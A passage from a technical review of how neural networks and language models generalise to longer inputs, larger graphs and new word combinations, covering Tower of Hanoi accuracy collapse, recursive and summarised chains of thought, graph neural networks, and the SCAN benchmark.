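With correlated errors, accuracy stays close to 100% for longer and then falls more steeply. For very long tasks, 1/(rc²) is small and 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)) is almost equal to it, so doubling the length divides accuracy by four. For any q, γ(q/2, x) is close to xᑫᐟ² divided by q/2 when x is small. Since x is proportional to 1/c², accuracy eventually falls in proportion to 1/cᑫ. The paper's appendix gives the same exponent, but its main text gives one twice as large. Independent errors make accuracy fall exponentially, which is eventually much faster.

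### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For every task except ordinary decimal addition and binary addition, the prompt told the models they were not expected to use code.

| Task | What the length c counts |
|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Items in the list |
| Repeatedly multiply a number and add another | Rounds |
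| Choose non-neighbouring numbers with the largest sum | Numbers in the list |
| Tower of Hanoi with ten disks | Moves requested |
| Add decimal numbers | Digits in each number |
| Add decimal numbers by a prescribed method | Digits in each number |
| Add binary numbers | Digits in each number |
| Multiply 7,869 by another number | Digits in the other number |

In the Tower of Hanoi task, the disks had random labels so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt explained how to find each move. To find which disk to move at move n, the model writes n in binary and finds the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed. Based on the fitted values of r and q, it falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far short of the 1,023 moves in a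 full solution.

The formula described most of the 24 combinations of task and model well. It overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists to reverse, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition, where the errors followed no regular pattern. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry. With this prompt, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy too.

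The fit is less informative about the cause of the errors. Uncorrelated errors with a variance proportional to c fit the data about as well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the correlated version because it gives smaller values of q, which they interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. Even these values range from 0.56 to 13.9 in the cases where the formula works, and 0.56 can't be a number of tokens. They also did not measure attention inside the models, so the proposed mechanism remains untested.

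A good fit cannot rule out missing knowledge, because a model that had memorised methods only for short inputs would also score almost perfectly at first and then decline. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match many declines of this shape. The failure on ordinary addition may have occurred because the model had no single consistent method. Models still collapsed when they were given the algorithm, which is better evidence that they don't simply lack the right instructions. But Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this collapse as a limit on reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to noise.

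Changing the model's method is a more direct test than fitting a curve. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried a label for its place value, similar to the labels that help small transformers add. According to the fitted curves, the length at which Flash got half the products right rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. This improvement would be expected if Flash had been attending to the wrong digits. However, the new prompt also described a different method in more detail, which could account for some of the improvement.

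### Failing on shorter problems

Models can fail on problems shorter than those in their training data, and accumulating noise cannot explain these failures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* found them in experiments with two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. A chain of thought shows the string after each operation.

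Small models trained from scratch on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters to make the string four letters long. For five-letter strings, the final answer needed about one correction per five letters, as it would if a single letter were missing.

The number of operations had a similar effect on larger pretrained models. After fine-tuning on two-operation problems, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved all new two-operation problems. Neither could solve one-operation problems. On three-operation problems, Llama-3-8B solved none and Qwen3-14B solved 0.26%. One operation is easier to apply than two, so the failure on one-operation problems shows that these models had learned to produce a chain of a fixed length.

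Nothing in the training data indicated that other lengths could occur. Packing strings into blocks and cutting the blocks at a fixed size exposed the model to more varied lengths and improved its accuracy on other lengths. In the experiments on the number of operations, adding one-step problems improved one-step accuracy but reduced two-step accuracy when the total amount of data stayed the same. Developers train reasoning models on solutions of many lengths, so these experiments are weak evidence about how those models perform on the Tower of Hanoi, but they show that writing out steps is not enough to make a model learn a procedure that works for every length.

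### When written steps hurt

Written reasoning can make length generalisation worse. *Boule or Baguette?* compared models that immediately judge whether a logical statement is true with models that write a proof first. The researchers generated more than 23 million statements with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

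Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered immediately on the two broad sets, which contain many different statements of a given size. They usually did worse on the two narrow, deep sets, whose statements need many proof steps. One of the narrow sets is based on the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these statements can be extremely long, and the 7-billion-weight Qwen model did up to 50 percentage points better on this set when it answered immediately.

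The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary errors of judgement, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so never gave an answer. A model can also answer a true-or-false question without working through the steps. In the other narrow set, the question is effectively whether one expression occurs in a list, which a model can check without a proof. The advantage of immediate answers may therefore not extend to the Tower of Hanoi, where the model must give the steps as its answer.

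A simpler experiment separated breadth from depth. Symbols formed B separate chains of D symbols each, and one-layer transformers had to decide whether one symbol led to another. They were trained on pairs that were close together and tested on pairs further apart. When the models answered directly, accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B². It stayed high when the models were first shown written steps listing the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. But doubling the network's width allowed chains twice as long with direct answers and only about 1.4 times as long with written steps, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a longer list.

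The models in both experiments learned from fixed, correct traces. Many reasoning models instead learn through reinforcement learning on traces they generate themselves. This may help them avoid proofs that never end, but neither experiment tested it.

### A separate context for each subproblem

If a long transcript is the problem, hiding most of it from the model should help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small six-layer transformers trained from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

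With an ordinary chain of thought, the model has the entire transcript in its context at every step. In the recursive version, it solves each subproblem in a new, empty context and returns only the answer to the original context. The same network runs at every level. Unlike the recursive system for long documents, this one uses no outside program.

Both versions trained on computations of at most 595 tokens. The table shows how often they got the final answer right.

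| Length relative to the training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

At twice the training length, the ordinary model did no better than guessing among the ten possible answers. The recursive model's accuracy fell noticeably only when individual subproblems became longer than those in training. A separate split limited training to ten levels of nested calls. On more deeply nested expressions, the ordinary model got steadily worse, while the recursive model remained accurate. Deeper expressions also tend to produce longer transcripts, so this split does not fully separate the effect of depth from that of length.

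Yang and colleagues explain the difference by how simple the competing rules are. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n of its random training examples, and this rule takes k bits to describe. Then with 95% probability, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most (k ln 2 + ln 20)/n. For 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this limit is 0.7%. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can imitate the recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights. The guarantee is therefore nearly as good for the ordinary model, which caught up on familiar lengths in the experiments when given enough data.

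The guarantee does not cover longer inputs, where the shortest rule may be wrong. For example, one task is to recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of these two strings can be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. A full transcript offers more opportunities for such shortcuts because it contains more information that happens to correlate with the right answer.

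Yang and colleagues tested whether models take these shortcuts by planting some in the training data. In one training set, a deeply nested call always returned the same value as the whole expression, but in the test it no longer did. The ordinary model copied the nested value 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% of the answers right, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. Across six planted shortcuts, the ordinary model scored at most 14.7% and the recursive model at least 86.0%. The comparison favours the recursive model, which had no access to the planted clues. The experiment shows that a model will use a shortcut in its transcript, but not that shortcuts caused the failures on longer expressions.

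### Solving Sudokus with millions of tokens

A model can also keep its context short by replacing old work with a summary. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and error. The model fills in numbers until it solves the puzzle, going back when it reaches a contradiction. After every 512 tokens of work, it writes down the current state of the search and continues from that summary alone.

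A transformer can learn a procedure from short examples and carry it out over a computation hundreds to thousands of times longer. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each need between one and nine million tokens. If fatal errors were independent, that success rate would require fewer than one fatal error per 12 million tokens.

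The training data contained each step of the search, and the state of a Sudoku takes up the same space however long the search lasts. Each segment therefore looks like the ones in training. The state of the Tower of Hanoi also stays the same size throughout, since the positions of ten disks fit in ten symbols. The result would not apply directly to multiplication, where longer numbers need more space.

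Without summaries, models failed on puzzles that needed much more reasoning than those in training. A six-layer model trained on puzzles of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly even at lengths well below that limit. Adding two layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, so the smaller model lacked capacity rather than numerical precision.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Raju and Netrapalli take *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues, to suggest that transformers lack the power to compute long compositions of functions. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate any computer program that runs for up to t steps if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of t. If the transformer summarises its chain of thought, they need to grow only with the logarithm of the memory the program uses.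 The proof does not cover training, but it means that the failures in *Faith and Fate* are not evidence of a limit on what transformers can compute when they write out their steps.

### Tests of newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models attempted nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and a program checked whether each solution was fully valid. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

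Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on rules of thumb, and expect true reasoning to decline gradually. Their own calculation for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test, because it shows that a constant error rate per move also produces a sharp collapse, as the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point. Errors within the solutions, such as illegal moves and states that contradict earlier steps, are more informative because they show that models fail to keep track of the puzzle's state.

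The sharp fall in accuracy that Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 therefore persisted in this later group of models. In Raju and Netrapalli's tests, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 also failed even when given the algorithm, as earlier models had. The reported failures on large river-crossing puzzles are not valid, because many of those puzzles had no solution and models could solve large ones that did. The puzzle tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the sizes at which accuracy collapsed may not be current limits.

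## Shortest paths and other tasks on larger graphs

A longer sequence differs from a shorter one mainly in its number of positions. A larger graph has more nodes, but it can also differ in how many neighbours its nodes have, how far apart they are and what share of the possible edges exists. The table shows this for three simple shapes. In a path, the nodes form a line. In a star, one central node has an edge to each of the others. In a complete graph, every pair of nodes has an edge.

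| Shape | Nodes | Most neighbours of any node | Longest distance in edges | Share of possible edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 64 | 2 | 63 | 3% |
| Path | 1,024 | 2 | 1,023 | 0.2% |
| Star | 64 | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Star | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Complete | 64 | 63 | 1 | 100% |
| Complete | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 | 100% |

Random graphs can grow in different ways too. If a script joins each pair of nodes with probability 0.1, the average node has about 6 neighbours in a graph of 64 nodes and about 102 in a graph of 1,024. If the script lowers the probability as the graph grows, the average number of neighbours can stay at about 6. A claim that a network works on graphs ten times larger therefore means little unless it specifies how the graphs grew.

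Many graph problems take so long to solve exactly that large examples with known answers are scarce. Developers would therefore like to train networks on small graphs and use them on large ones, which requires size generalisation.

### Shortest paths, round by round

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from a starting node to every other node. It gives the start a distance of 0 and every other node a large number, here 1,000, to mark it as not yet reached. In each round, for every node, it adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge. The node's new distance is the smallest of these sums and its own current distance.

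Suppose nodes A, B, C and D form a path whose edges have lengths 2, 3 and 4, and the start is A.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In round 2, for example, C's new distance is 5, the smallest of its current 1,000, 2 + 3 = 5 through B, and 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 through D.

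One round corresponds to one layer of a graph neural network (GNN). The layer applies a small network to each neighbour's state and the connecting edge, then combines the results to update the node. If the layer combines results by taking their minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers. The same addition works for any number of neighbours.

Many GNNs add up the results instead, and the rest of the network must recover the minimum from the total. If one neighbour provides a route of length 5 and 99 others provide routes of length 7, the minimum is 5 but the sum is 698. The network can learn to transform the messages so that their sum gives roughly the right answer for nodes with few neighbours, but a node with a hundred neighbours may still produce a total far outside the training range.

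### Straight lines outside the training range

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained what happens to such totals. They studied ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GNNs usually contain small networks of this kind. They proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from zero in any fixed direction. In experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost immediately outside the training range. A network that learned x² between −10 and 10 and continued with its slope at 10 would output 300 for x = 20 instead of 400.

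Adding lengths is a linear operation, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it correctly if the training data vary in every direction. Networks failed even on linear functions when one input stayed constant in training or when some inputs were always negative. Taking a minimum is not linear, so Xu and colleagues proposed that GNNs extrapolate well when the architecture or the input format supplies the non-linear steps and the network has to learn only linear ones. They proved this for a simplified case and supported it with experiments on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of neighbours any node has, and predicting how several bodies move under the forces between them.

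The drawback is that the designer has to know which operation to build in. Taking a minimum suits shortest paths, much as place-value labels suit addition, but it would not help count edges, which requires a sum.

### Neighbourhoods missing from small graphs

Even when a GNN has the right operation available, training may find a solution that works only on small graphs. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) traced this to the patterns around each node. If all nodes start with the same state, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those neighbours has, and so on. A GNN with d layers must give the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern.

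Yehudai and colleagues also proved that a GNN with two more layers can assign any output to each pattern in a finite set, independently of the others. So if every large graph contains a pattern that no small graph has, some network solves the task perfectly on small graphs but makes arbitrarily large errors on large ones. For example, a network that counts edges could output the correct number of neighbours for every node with no more neighbours than the maximum in training, and an arbitrary number for nodes with more.

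Two graphs can have almost no patterns in common even when one is only twice the size of the other. In a random graph of 1,000 nodes with edge probability 0.1, almost every node has between 70 and 130 neighbours. With 2,000 nodes and the same probability, almost every node has between 150 and 250.

In controlled experiments, Yehudai and colleagues found that GNNs tended to learn solutions that fail on large graphs when those graphs contained unfamiliar patterns, even though there was a solution that works for all sizes. They also proved that a one-layer GNN trained to count edges on insufficiently varied graphs almost never learns the general rule. For example, if every training graph has twice as many edges as nodes, doubling the number of nodes gives the right answer for all of them.

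Their main remedy trains the network to describe local patterns in both small and large graphs, but trains it on the actual task only with small ones, so the large graphs don't need known answers. This modestly improved accuracy on large graphs, by 4% on average across several real datasets.

### A guarantee from a few small paths

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) proved that a carefully chosen training set can rule out solutions that fit the training graphs but fail on others. They assume that every possible graph is close, by some measure of distance, to a graph in a finite training set, and that the correct answer changes only slightly between close graphs. They also add a regulariser, a penalty during training that keeps the network's output from changing too much between close graphs. If the network is accurate on the training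 graphs, it must then be nearly right on every other graph, because neither the correct answer nor the output can differ much between that graph and the training graph close to it.

The guarantee covers networks that combine messages by minimum, maximum or average, but not by sum on graphs where nodes can have any number of neighbours. A sum can count neighbours, and nodes with 10, 11, 12 or more neighbours all need different answers. No finite training set can contain examples close to all of these cases. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that training with sums must fail.

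Wittig and colleagues constructed a training set of just K + 1 path graphs for teaching a network K rounds of Bellman–Ford. The network has K layers and takes minimums, and the regulariser penalises the absolute size of its weights by different amounts in different layers. If the training loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, for ε < 1/2, the error on a distance x is at most ε(x + 1) on any graph. With ε = 0.01, a distance of 9 is off by at most 0.1. However, the edge lengths in the training set and the strength of the penalty both grow exponentially with K.

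Wittig and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a few small graphs built from paths. The score in the table is the average error divided by x + 1, so lower is better. The mixed set contains random graphs, paths, stars and complete graphs.

| Test | 64 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, about 6 neighbours per node | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| Random graphs, neighbours increase with size | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
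| Mixed set | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |
| Mixed set, ordinary penalty on absolute weights | 0.0061 | 0.0056 |
| Mixed set, penalty on squared weights | 0.0336 | 0.0369 |
| Mixed set, standard network without a marked start | 0.8393 | 0.8217 |
| Mixed set, two layers for three rounds | 1.5381 | 0.5721 |

Errors barely changed as graphs became 16 times larger, even when nodes gained many more neighbours. But all rows except the last require only two rounds of Bellman–Ford, so they show that the networks can handle more nodes and neighbours, not longer routes. The networks failed when they had fewer layers than the task had rounds. A three-layer network completed three rounds with a score of 0.0075 on the mixed set at 64 nodes. Applying a two-layer network twice gave four rounds with a score of 0.0040, which suggests that repetition could handle longer routes, although four rounds is very few.

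### How much of the graph an answer depends on

Whether a fixed number of layers is enough depends on the task. A distance after two rounds of Bellman–Ford depends only on nodes and edges within two steps, so a GNN with two layers can calculate it in a graph of any size. A full shortest path can depend on nodes much farther away. On a path of 1,024 nodes, information from one end needs 1,023 rounds to reach the other.

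Some answers depend on the whole graph but only slightly on its distant parts. Wittig and colleagues analysed one example, PageRank, which measures the importance of web pages. Each round of the calculation multiplies the largest possible remaining error by a damping factor below 1. With a factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 whether the graph has a hundred nodes or a billion.

Other tasks depend on distant parts of the graph as much as on near ones. A graph's chromatic number, for example, is the smallest number of colours its nodes need so that no two neighbours match. It is two for a ring of 100 nodes and three for a ring of 101. Every node has two neighbours in both rings, so an algorithm that uses local information can tell them apart only by following the ring all the way round.

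### Thirty textbook algorithms

The CLRS benchmark contains 30 algorithms from a standard textbook and is designed to have test problems much larger than the training problems, according to *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026). Networks usually train on problems with at most 16 nodes and are tested on problems with 64. *ORION* (2026) uses sizes of 16 and 64 for a text version of eight of the tasks. Training data can also include hints, which show the algorithm's intermediate states.

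Average scores on the 64-node test are now close to the maximum. *FloydNet* (2026) trains a separate network for each task. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tests both separate networks and a single network for all 30 tasks.

| System | Average of 30 tasks | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| FloydNet, published score | 96.64% | 100% |
| FloydNet, trained without hints | 94.81% | 75.10% |
| *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separate networks | 97.04% | 72.97% |
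| *Attention at Absolute Zero*, one network | 97.20% | 79.62% |

Depth-first search explores one route as far as possible, then backs up and tries another. Each step depends on every node already visited, so the work is hard to do in parallel. The single network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* repeated its main block eight times for every other task but once per node for depth-first search. The task can be solved without FloydNet's hints, since a variant trained in another setting also scored 100%.

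High scores do not show that a network follows the textbook algorithm. In *FloydNet*, the network's internal states matched the steps of an algorithm for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, but the paper cautions that this match does not establish that the network faithfully executes the algorithm. The official test also uses inputs only four times the training size, so it gives limited information about performance on graphs with thousands of nodes. *FloydNet* extends its tests to 256 nodes.

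### When a small graph can stand in for a large one

Algorithmic tasks have exact answers at every size, but many graph tasks concern overall properties, such as how dense a network is. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for such tasks. It starts from a choice of which small and large inputs count as equivalent. For example, a small input can be treated as equivalent to a larger one made by duplicating every item, or to one made by adding zeros. The table shows how each of these changes affects three ways of combining numbers.

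| Operation | −3, −1 | Duplicated: −3, −3, −1, −1 | With zeros: −3, −1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Average | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Maximum | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A network is compatible with a choice of equivalence if it gives the same output for equivalent inputs. Averages and maximums are compatible with duplication, while sums are compatible with added zeros. The task must also be compatible with the same choice. Replacing every node of a graph with two copies quadruples the number of edges, so counting edges is not compatible with duplication. Dividing the count by the square of the number of nodes makes it compatible.

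Compatibility covers only exact copies, and real large graphs are not exact copies of small ones. Levin and colleagues therefore also require continuity, meaning that inputs close to each other, whatever their sizes, produce outputs close to each other. If a network meets both conditions, its outputs converge when its inputs approach a common limit as they grow. Levin and colleagues' bound on the error at large sizes is smaller when the training inputs are larger and when the network's output changes less sharply with its input.

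The experiments support matching the network to the task. A network based on averages generalised best to larger sets when estimating a statistic of the distribution that produced a set of points, and a network based on maximums did best when finding the point furthest from the origin. Continuity was not sufficient. A standard GNN met both conditions on a task measuring the density of triangles (three nodes all connected to one another), but it performed poorly because it could not represent the answer.

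*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to metanetworks, which predict the properties of other neural networks from their weights. These treat the other network's neurons as nodes and its weights as edges. The metanetworks remained accurate on networks up to 42 times as wide as those they had learned from, when all these networks had been trained using μP, a scaling rule that keeps training similar across widths. They performed worse without μP, because the larger networks then had a different kind of weights as well as more of them.

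Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, separate these two effects. They bound the difference between a network's outputs on two graphs by the sum of a random sampling error for each graph and a term for the difference between the processes that generated them. The sampling errors shrink roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of nodes in the graph. Training on larger graphs can therefore reduce the sampling errors, but it can't remove a difference in structure. The theory concerns dense graphs, where the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it does not directly cover road maps, where most junctions have only a few roads.

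### Communities and triangles

In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks on the same kind of artificial graph: identifying which community each node belonged to and counting all the triangles in the graph. They trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700.

Accuracy at identifying communities fell by only about 2%. A node's own features and those of its neighbours reveal much about its community, and more distant nodes add little. Even at the training sizes, only three of the designs counted triangles well: GIN, which sums messages from neighbours; GPS, which adds attention across the whole graph; and Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which uses a richer form of message passing. On larger graphs, GIN failed, but GPS stayed accurate, as did Neural Sheaf Diffusion until it ran out of memory at the largest size.

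Van Langendonck and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between local and global tasks, but this explains only part of it, since a triangle is itself a local structure. Standard message passing also cannot reliably detect triangles. For example, GIN cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes if all nodes start with the same state, because both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each. It has to estimate the count from other properties of the graph, and their relationship to the count can change with size. In a simple random graph with an average of 10 neighbours per node, the expected number of triangles is about 167 whether the graph has 100 nodes or 700. A network that had learned an average number of triangles per node from the smaller graph would overestimate the total on the larger one. The graphs in the experiment were more complex, but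 similar errors could explain GIN's failure.

### Hubs in growing networks

Epidemics and gene regulation can also be described by graphs, with a number at each node that changes over time. In *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026) trained networks to predict such changes on graphs of 64 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192, a factor of 128. In all five systems they studied, the state x of node i changes at the rate

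f(xᵢ) + Σ g(xᵢ)h(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over its neighbours j. The trained model has the same form, with small neural networks in place of f, g and h. The architecture therefore matches the task, and a sum is the right operation.

Whether the models generalised depended mostly on hubs, which are nodes with far more neighbours than average. An exponent controls how common hubs are, and a lower exponent means stronger hubs.

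| Exponent | Systems that generalised to larger graphs |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | Epidemic |
| 3.0 | Epidemic, chemical reactions |
| 3.9 | Epidemic, chemical reactions, gene regulation, population dynamics, brain activity |

By a standard estimate, making a graph 128 times larger gives its largest hub about 80 times as many neighbours when the exponent is 2.1, but only about 5 times as many when it is 3.9. Laber and colleagues showed that a node's state grows with its number of neighbours in the gene, population and brain models. In these models, hubs in large graphs therefore reach states outside the training range, where the small networks are unreliable. The state doesn't grow this way in the epidemic or chemical models, but the error for the chemical model still increased on graphs with the strongest hubs, so this explanation is incomplete.

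Clustering, or how often a node's neighbours were connected to each other, mattered less. The results show that a matching architecture can still fail when larger graphs give its parts values outside the range they were trained on.

### Valid bounds for a hard problem

For some problems, a system can use a GNN on large graphs without relying on it to be accurate. Max-Cut is the task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. No known algorithm solves it efficiently for every large graph. Exact solvers split the problem into smaller cases and need an upper bound on what each case could achieve, so that they can discard those that cannot beat the best division found so far.

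A common upper bound comes from labelling each node with an arrow of length 1 instead of +1 or −1. For a triangle whose edges all have weight 1, the best division cuts two edges, and arrows 120 degrees apart give a bound of 2.25. Every division cuts a whole number of edges, so the bound proves that no division can cut more than two.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GNN to predict these bounds. A final correction makes every prediction a valid upper bound, however inaccurate the network is. For the triangle, a bound of 2.8 would prove that two edges are the best possible, while with a bound of 3.1 the solver would have to search further. Poor size generalisation would therefore slow the solver but could not produce a wrong answer. The method reduced the computation needed for the bounding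 step by a factor of up to 10.6 compared with Mosek, a leading conventional solver, and training required no solved examples.

### Graphs written out as text

Language models can also read a graph as a list of connections. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion weights on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 150. The models estimated 12 properties, such as density, number of triangles and average distance. They read the graphs as either adjacency lists, which give each node followed by its neighbours, or edge lists, which give pairs of connected nodes.

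The scores are rank correlations, averaged over the properties. A score of 1 means the model ordered the graphs correctly, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one.

| Model and format | 20–30 nodes | 60–70 | 100–110 | 140–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, adjacency list | 0.987 | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, edge list | 0.977 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.596 |
| Phi-4-mini, adjacency list | 0.984 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.749 |
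| Phi-4-mini, edge list | 0.975 | 0.801 | 0.748 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, adjacency list | 0.985 | 0.806 | 0.841 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edge list | 0.975 | 0.761 | 0.832 | 0.658 |

The format matters because an adjacency list keeps a node's neighbours together, while an edge list can scatter them across the text. A larger graph also produces a longer text, so the test combines size and length generalisation.

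These scores are more lenient than exact match, since a model that doubled every correct value would still score 1. Both formats also begin with the numbers of nodes and edges, so a model can work out the density and the average number of neighbours without reading any connections.

In a separate test, Podstawski fine-tuned the models on graphs of enzymes and examined each property. Two of the three models perfectly ranked the graphs by the largest number of neighbours of any node, which a model can find by comparing the entries in an adjacency list. Correlations for average distance were between 0.78 and 0.83. For the chromatic number, one model gave the same answer for every graph, and the other two scored 0.19 and 0.01. The test graphs were no larger than those in training, so the models had not learned to estimate the chromatic number even at familiar sizes.

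## Commands and sentences that recombine known words

Several artificial datasets test compositional generalisation by putting familiar words in new arrangements, which need not be longer than those in training. In most of them, a network translates a command or sentence into a formal version of its meaning, such as a list of actions or a database query, and is scored on how often its output exactly matches the correct one.

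### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands made from 13 words. A network has to turn each command into a sequence drawn from six actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP, four times over |

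Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch on several splits of these commands, trying 180 designs on each. The table gives the best design's average over five runs.

| Split | Commands kept for the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer outputs | Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| New uses of "turn left" | Those combining "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
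| New uses of "jump" | Those combining "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random split measures ordinary recombination, because each test command is new but its pieces occur many times in training. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right.

The second split tests productivity, since every word and modifier is familiar and only the length of the output is new. Much of the failure occurred because the network ended its output too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce output of the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

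The last two splits test systematicity. In each, one command appears in training only by itself, "turn left" in one split and "jump" in the other, but the scores differ enormously. Commands such as "walk left" also produce the action LTURN, so LTURN appears in many training sequences even though "turn left" is never part of a longer command. JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". The network's vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest match for "jump" scored 0.15, so the network had not grouped it with the other verbs.

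Lake and Baroni concede that this split may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 added commands, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The network could learn to recombine "jump", but it needed many examples to do so, and a person would probably need none.

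A network with a high score can also fail in unexpected ways. In a typical run on the "turn left" split, all 45 mistakes were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. The network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used fairer splits, in which training shows each word in many contexts and the test combines the words in a new way, as in "jump around right". Recurrent networks generalised to a considerable degree, but Hupkes and colleagues report that this follow-up study still found no compositional learning. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even a perfect score might be only weak evidence of it.

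### Measuring how new the combinations are

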